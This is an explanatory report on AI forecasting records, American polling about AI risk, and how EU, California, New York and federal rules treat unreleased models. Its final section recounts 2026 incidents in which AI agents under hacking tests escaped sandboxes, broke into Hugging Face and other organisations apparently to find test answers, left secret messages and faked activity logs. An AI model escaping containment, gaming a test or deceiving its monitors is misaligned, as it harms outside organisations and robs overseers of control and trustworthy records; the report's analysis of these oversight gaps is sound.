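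Their largest error was about revenue: people paid for AI much sooner than even these enthusiasts had expected. The survey had given them an out-of-date figure for current revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low.

That result goes against the usual pattern, in which AI beats forecasts on tests but falls short of them in the real world. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, had found something close to that pattern in 69 questions from a contest commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by so little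 that it could have been chance. Prieto doubted that all of these measures had much to do with AI progress. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations.

People who follow AI research closely can also overestimate its pace. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group estimated that progress in 2025 had run at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. But revenue again exceeded the forecast. The group had expected OpenAI's revenue to reach a yearly rate of $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

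In 2026 the errors reversed again, and progress was underestimated. A forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of their mid-January predictions, for METR's time horizon on software tasks, already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

None of these contests recorded which AI products people had been using, and no published study isolates the effect of products on forecasts. A proper test would randomly assign similar forecasters to different products, such as a free chatbot or the best coding agent, and compare their predictions with what happened a year or two later. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the AI experts' lead over the superforecasters came from reading papers, using better tools or liking their own subject.

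### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks judges technology mainly by whether it works for customers. He has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year.

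Brooks mainly argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people wrongly expect one to move at the speed of another. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought them gloomy in 2018. In mid-2026, he settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

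| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 13 areas |
| A robot that helps elderly people wash, dress and get out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| Weekly or more frequent tourist flights to the edge of space | By 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
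| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models took off in 2023 |
| A driverless taxi between any two points in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo already offers this |

Brooks was right about the first three and too optimistic about space tourism. He also counts language models as a success, though he admits that he had no idea in 2018 what the next big thing would be. This is generous, because he expected researchers to move beyond deep learning, and they instead found much more to do with it, including building language models.

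The last prediction matters most here because, on a plain reading, it came true years earlier than Brooks expected. Waymo's passengers ride in a car that nobody is driving, which is what most people in 2018 would have understood by a driverless taxi. Brooks, however, puts such cases in a separate category, for things that look like what he predicted but depend on people out of sight. Waymo's remote staff can give a car instructions when its software can't resolve a situation, and the company pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. That dependence showed in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

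Brooks's record also benefits from the form of his predictions. Most new things do not happen in any given year, so "not before 2028" is a safer bet than "by 2028". In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did as well as the typical forecaster. Still, Brooks made his predictions when car companies were promising the opposite, and a business planned around them would have done better than one planned around the promises. His approach works well for machines that have to work on streets and in homes, but it would have been little help in predicting an Olympiad gold medal, which did not depend on finding customers.

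### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel has publicly changed his mind about how much products reveal about the research frontier. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten. Patel (2025) wrote that the experience "has extended my timelines", mainly because a model did not learn from his corrections as a human editor would. He put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032.

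In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still thought models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. He argued that companies hire people all the time, so they would not need decades to adopt AI if it could do a worker's job.

AI's progress in mathematics led Patel (2026) to shorten his estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Within about two years, AI had gone from struggling with school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours.

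Patel extends the argument from proofs to AI research. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the result, and much of AI research is like this, since a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error on unseen text. In mathematics, solving problem after problem may not give people what they want, which is new concepts and understanding. An AI company mostly wants a better model and cares less about whether anyone understands why a method works. If AI can do this research, Patel expects it to fit years of general progress into one.

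Patel's experience as a user of AI has hardly changed, but he has changed his mind about what it shows. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he replied to a reader who worked with AI every day and objected that its performance at work looked nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize Problem, but "it can't be my video editor". In 2025 he had treated that kind of failure as a reason to expect slow progress. By 2026 he thought it showed little about how soon AI could improve itself.

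Patel also discussed the objection that somebody has to choose what to measure, and that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure an AI can't cheat on. He replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. This is partly convincing, but a clear measure may not be enough. The agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method had a clear measure to improve, and their methods still fell far short of the human one.

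Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI research could speed up but questions how far the process would go. With a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, better AI would have to keep finding much better ways to use them, and he doesn't think the evidence for this is strong. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the same chance above 50 percent.

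Erdil expects the longest wait of the three, even though he works at Google, which has some of the strongest unreleased models, and Patel and Kokotajlo don't work for an AI company. He may not have seen Google's best systems, and one person's view doesn't show what insiders in general think. But their disagreement is mostly about what will happen after AI gets good at research, and trying today's best model, released or not, would not resolve it.

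Some evidence may come as soon as 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

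## Do experiences with AI products shape how people see its risks?

Most people don't follow forecasting contests or research on training methods, so the AI products they have used may strongly affect how dangerous they think AI is. One fear is that weak products make people complacent. On this view, someone who has seen a search engine recommend putting glue on pizza will not believe that a stronger system, which they can't try, could hack into a bank.

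The claim assumes that people judge the AI they can't see by the AI they have used, and that they fear AI more when they think it is more capable. If both are true, heavy users of the best coding agents should worry more than users of free chatbots about dangers that require capable AI, such as automated hacking. Users of free chatbots should worry more about dangers that come from mistakes, such as bad medical advice, because weaker products make more mistakes. A survey with only a general question about whether people are "concerned about AI" combines the two kinds of danger, so it could find no difference between the groups even if products strongly affected both kinds of concern.

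### Do people who use AI worry more?

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so their idea of AI must come largely from elsewhere. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent used chatbots and 24 percent did so every day. ChatGPT had by far the most users, at 44 percent of adults, while only 6 percent used Claude. These figures sort people by brand, so a "ChatGPT user" could have a free account or the most expensive subscription. We therefore can't use them to compare users of strong and weak tools, which we would need to do to test whether the tools people use shape how they see AI's risks.

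Among workers who used AI, 42 percent worried about fewer job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of workers who did not use it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed this comparison in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Using AI at work may have shown people how much of their job it could do. But people whose work suits AI are also more likely to use it, and they would have reason to worry even if they had never tried it.

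Fear can also keep people away from AI, which distorts such comparisons in the other direction. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 40 percent of worried people use it, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. Then 40 percent of users and 60 percent of non-users will be worried, a gap of 20 points, even if using AI changes nobody's opinion. This probably happens to a modest extent. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they stayed away from chatbots, lack of interest was the most common major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy.

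Differences by age fit the claim slightly better. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. In the Pew survey, people under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48 percent expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. But young people also have more to lose if AI takes jobs, because more of their careers are ahead of them.

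Experts' views are harder to reconcile with the claim. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, who presumably knew much more than the public about the strongest systems. Only 25 percent of them were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 56 percent of the public, and 76 percent expected to benefit personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Their careers may explain much of this optimism. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expected a positive future with AI. Differences in access to AI seem unlikely to explain most of that gap.

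People who have worked in the technology industry seem about as worried as Americans overall that technology could cause human extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 43 percent of them were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. The question was not specifically about AI, and many technology workers have never worked on AI.

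### Distrust and fear together

Most of the 1,397 American adults Quinnipiac University polled in March 2026 both distrusted AI and worried about it, which would be surprising if a low opinion of AI products made people complacent. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026), 76 percent thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about it. At least 56 percent must therefore have given both answers (76 + 80 − 100).

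Liking the product doesn't seem to remove the worry either. In the Pew survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Only 49 percent used chatbots, so the 30 percent amounts to about six in ten users. Yet 40 percent of adults expected AI to be bad for society, and only 16 percent expected it to be good.

Part of the explanation is that unreliable AI can itself be frightening. A chatbot that invents facts is a nuisance to someone planning a holiday, but it could kill people if a hospital relied on it. People can also think poorly of today's products and still fear what comes next. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that "future AI systems" could threaten human survival.

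Several other polls in 2026 found widespread unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported one by the magazine The Argument.

| Source and fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
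| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 5,119 adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 2% too slow |
| Jain, May–June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Labow, September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Adults nationwide | Threat to human survival from future AI | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

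The gap between 73 and 27 percent is partly due to wording, since being "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat is a much weaker view than thinking extinction is likely. The two questions about speed gave nearly the same result in February and September, but this doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because 16 percent of people in the Pew survey said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion. Among people who took a side in the Pew survey, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly.

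Jain's poll suggests a weaker version of the complacency claim. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. People may accept that AI is dangerous without feeling that the danger is close. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,026 Swedes. About a third expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines, but many placed them more than 20 years away. Weak products could well encourage people to expect a long wait, but neither survey connected people's answers to the products they had used.

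Politics may now shape how people see AI's risks more than products do. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Both groups could buy the same chatbots, so better products alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

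### What happens when people see AI make mistakes?

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because researchers control what each participant sees. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between forecasts from a human and a statistical algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

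Logg, Minson and Moore later found, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. This and the earlier finding can both be true if people start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once they see it fail.

The kind of mistakes people see could also matter. In Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants expected ChatGPT to do well on mathematics problems that people find easy and badly on problems that people find hard, even though its success on them was unrelated to human difficulty. In a second experiment, with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, people lost more trust after an answer unlike anything a sensible person would say than after other answers that were equally unhelpful. Many people reacted the same way when chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

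People also tend to assume that how well an AI system does one task indicates how well it will do others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants kept assuming this even after seeing evidence against it. But they also overestimated how well AI would do compared with themselves, so not all of their errors led them to underrate it.

A newer experiment with generative AI found weaker reactions. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans a tool that drew diagrams from written requests. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then stated the most they would pay for a chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn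 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

Seeing more failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids only slightly more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25), and the difference could easily be chance. The overall drop was 6 cents, but a drop of 20 would be justified if people expected the tool to fail as often as it did in the demonstration. A tool that works nine times in ten pays an average of 45 cents, and one that works half the time pays 25. Participants had to write their own requests, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill.

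These experiments give some support to the idea that people judge AI by the mistakes they see. But they measured trust, expectations or willingness to use a tool, not fear. A person who stops using a chatbot after a bad answer might conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, or that it is too unreliable to be trusted with anything important. Both conclusions would look the same in Dietvorst and colleagues' data.

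### Does telling people about stronger AI change their minds?

Other experiments measured beliefs about risk directly, but gave people forecasts or arguments instead of an AI product to try. In a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, 2,440 Americans read either no forecast or one saying that AI able to cause widespread job losses might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment. The nearer dates generally did not worry people more than 2060 did, and the forecasts did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

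UC Merced's press account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, says instead that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The researchers' summary is the better source, and any effect was small in both accounts. Participants also hardly changed their view of when job losses would occur. If reading that AI might take jobs within two years doesn't make people expect losses sooner, news of an unreleased model may not either.

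A live event had a larger effect on a much more unusual audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk based on a book Soares co-wrote, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then raised objections and questions in a longer conversation. The 89 people who answered both before and after raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

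Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, rising by an average of 12 points. They fell by 4 points among the ten who described themselves as experts. Most of that audience was already very worried, whereas AI researchers in 2023 had given a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question. The event also had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which had people with machine learning experience read short texts about AI risk, found no significant change in their beliefs. So arguments may change the views of people who are new to the subject, but not of those who have already heard them.

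None of these experiments tested the complacency claim. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use either a weak product or a strong one, then ask them about particular dangers and when they might arrive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the share who are worried. If about half are worried, each group needs 400 people to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and 1,600 to detect one of 5 points. Menon and Zhang's sample was large enough to detect a 10-point difference. Giving people enough time with a coding agent to find out what it can do would be harder than recruiting enough of them.

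### Risks that products show and risks they don't

Everyday products give people direct experience of some dangers. People who use a chatbot for long will catch it making things up, and some may notice that they are growing attached to it. In the Pew survey, 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship. When Pew asked people who were concerned about AI to describe its main risk in their own words, the most common answer, from 27 percent, was that it would weaken human abilities and relationships. One teacher worried that children would never have to struggle with "what real learning is".

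AI products show some people the risk to their jobs more directly than others. A copywriter can see a chatbot write an advertisement, but someone in another trade may have to imagine AI doing their work. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. Fear about jobs has grown as AI has improved. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56 percent in April 2025. The share who feared for their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent.

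A normal chat shows almost nothing about how well AI can hack, and filters like Fable 5's hide this ability even from paying customers. Loss of control is even harder to observe. A chatbot that can only write text has few opportunities to resist its instructions, and if a stronger model resisted them inside an AI company, customers would only know if somebody told them.

Regular use doesn't teach people much about how AI works, either. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. Only 28 percent knew that chatbots answer by predicting likely words, while 45 percent thought they looked up the exact answer in a database. The figures were almost the same among regular users, at 27 and 44 percent. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that chatbots can make things up. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database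 has little reason to expect that it might pursue a goal.

People rely on films, the news and what AI companies tell them to learn about dangers they can't observe. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Yam told Wiblin that many of the written answers about AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Those films came out decades before ChatGPT, so they may explain why people who have only used weak products can still imagine AI escaping human control.

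News probably mattered more than experience with AI products in 2026. By September, AI models had broken into real systems during tests, and the heads of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In a Politico poll that month, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took this to mean that the public believed the AI leaders' warnings. But 74 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in those leaders. People may have believed the warnings because executives seldom speak badly of their own products, or they may have been worried already.

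The Quinnipiac poll suggests that people may keep their own experience of AI separate from what they hear about hidden systems. After a summer of warnings about AI agents, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

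### Are the warnings publicity?

Some critics say that attention to hidden systems mainly helps the companies that own them. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is, and customers can't test that claim by trying the model. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but later found no strong evidence of any. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about seven months before its shares began trading, when a reputation for having the strongest model was very valuable.

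The critics' best evidence is a result that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72 percent of attempts, compared with about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which had already been fixed. Without those two flaws, the model fully succeeded in only 4.4 percent of attempts. Someone who heard only the 72 percent figure would have overestimated what Mythos Preview could do to an up-to-date browser.

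Anthropic also published the lower figure, which an advertiser would have had little reason to do. The UK AI Security Institute's tests and Epoch AI's analysis of cyber benchmarks supported part of the warning.

If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they aren't working. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be foolish to encourage such opinions. But investors and business customers, who matter more to an AI company's income, may react differently. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delays, though perhaps for another reason.

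Most Americans don't think AI is overhyped. In the Pew results that Yam described, 21 percent said people were making AI a bigger deal than it really was, while 36 percent said they were making it a smaller deal. This doesn't show the critics are wrong, since successful publicity would produce the same result.

The publicity argument is most convincing when a company describes how far ahead its model is, as Anthropic did with its steepest trend line for Mythos Preview. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the argument is a poor reason to dismiss the danger altogether. It also doesn't explain why employees told Mills that the best internal models should never be released. Many of them probably own shares in their companies, and they were asking their employers to give up sales.

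## What do rules tied to public release miss?

Some employees who spoke to Mills want the strongest AI models to stay inside the companies that built them. If that happened, several of AI developers' legal duties would never apply to those models, because the duties begin only when a company gives outsiders access to a model.

Lawmakers have good reasons to tie rules to public release. A release is easy to observe, since the company announces it and customers, researchers, journalists and competitors then examine the product. It is also when outsiders who can't inspect the model begin to rely on it. And if duties begin at release, researchers can try and abandon ideas without asking permission.

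Product law is often tied to public release, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that its assumptions don't fit AI. It assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone depends on it, and that the danger comes from customers' use. But an AI model can be doing important work inside the company that built it months before its release. The laws now in force cover some of that period, though how much depends on their wording.

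### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats models, such as GPT-5, separately from systems, such as ChatGPT. The developer of a general-purpose model takes on duties by "placing on the market", which means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Duties for a system can also start with "putting into service", which includes supplying the system "for own use". A company that sets up a system for its own staff in the EU can therefore have duties without selling anything.

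Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law but create no duties themselves. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would apply to most models in regular internal use, because a model needs tools and connections to be useful to staff, and adding them turns it into a system.

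However, the same recital adds that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes", provided these processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exception makes Kwon and Casper's conclusion less secure. They cite Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code. A regulator could argue that a model is essential to a chatbot if it writes most of the chatbot's code, and the company could reply that an older model would have been good enough. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that these boundaries are untested.

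The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering a model that researchers trained to misbehave in order to study it, but not one that helps a company build its next commercial product. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, though not testing in real-world conditions.

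Rules triggered by public release can cover weaker models and miss stronger ones. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post their models and code online alongside a paper may become liable under the Act. But a company that privately tests a far stronger model may have no duties to anyone.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the rules for the most powerful models. Developers who sign it promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper point out that when a model stays internal, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

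Developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### California and New York

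California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes a limited release to business partners. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, such as an outside tester, doesn't count.

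A developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions by the day it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

SB 53 also covers internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that addresses the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. In the framework, the company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential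 and exempt from California's public records law.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before it reached partners, and the public report was not due until partners had it. The summaries come every three months, so those six weeks could have fallen entirely between two of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and later signed amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53 and requires the same confidential summaries. It is stricter in some details, since a company needs the state's agreement to change the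 three-month schedule and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York has also added a duty that begins well before release. A large company must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. But the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials will know which companies to question without knowing which models to ask about. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

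### Federal review

The federal government tests some models before release, but only under agreements with the developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

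President Trump went further in June with Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to create classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval.

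Officials can see a model earlier because the 30 days end at the limited release, not the general release. If the order had existed in the spring, a full review of Mythos Preview could have begun 30 days before partners received it. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 12 days.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that officials presented the finished framework to companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it from people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Officials reportedly asked for models that were close to ready for launch. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models.

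Nolan also relayed an Axios report that a company's employees would have limited access to a model during its review. If that is right, the framework goes further than the European and state rules by restricting a company's own use of a model before release. But the limit would last only for the review, and staff may already have used earlier versions for months.

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the government is doing too much, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

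| Rules | Due at release | Possible or due earlier | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed report on the model | Safety framework, reports of serious incidents | Commission can investigate and fine |
| California's SB 53 | Public transparency report | Safety framework, confidential summaries, reports of critical incidents | In force |
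| New York's RAISE Act | Public transparency report | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Federal framework | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Agreed with companies, unpublished |

### Three gaps

Before the EU could enforce its rules and before the federal framework existed, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how laws treat internal use. They call one scope ambiguity, meaning it is unclear which internal uses a law covers. Neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensively", so a company could say it was still testing a model that hundreds of its engineers relied on every day.

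A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a more obvious gap. It would require developers to give officials code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar those that did not comply from deploying a model. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban could not apply to a developer that never released its model.

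Rules tied to public release can also miss gradual changes to models used inside a company. Regulators can assess each version of a product on sale, but engineers may retrain an internal model on their own code, connect it to other models or give it new permissions at any time. At the pace METR estimated in November 2026, the length of task that models can manage grows about 1.8-fold in three months, or only about 4.5 percent a week if spread evenly. A company could honestly call each week's change minor and still be reporting on a much more capable system by its next summary.

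The European code deals with this better than the state laws because it can require a developer to update its report on a model when the model gets new tools or more computing power. But the developer still judges whether a change is large enough to matter.

Kwon and Casper's most convincing point is that officials can't request details of an unreleased model they have never heard of, nor can customers complain about one they have never used. California will receive summaries without the test results behind them, and has no independent way to check their accuracy. The federal framework improves on this by giving officials the model itself, but its tests concern hacking, and companies decide whether to take part.

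### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion. Days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test of how well its models could hack. The test ran with the models' safety filters switched off, on a network that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not released.

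Around 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nolan reported that OpenAI researchers later traced the trouble to early May, when agents working on difficult test tasks began leaving notes for one another.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar cases. Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems. Irregular, an outside firm involved in Meta's test, said that someone had misconfigured the test environment, as in Anthropic's case, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed one.

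The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests in July, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's security partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so some incidents involved a model that was no longer secret. But all the incidents happened during tests, so stopping OpenAI's product releases would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

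SB 53 was in force at the time but did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The duty to report critical incidents also applies to internal use, so the fact that one of the models was unreleased did not exempt OpenAI. But most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

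The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion appears not to cover it, although KQED's account suggests that it does. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer, but the law also requires it to show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the office may have thought it did not. METR's report came out in late August, after the hearing.

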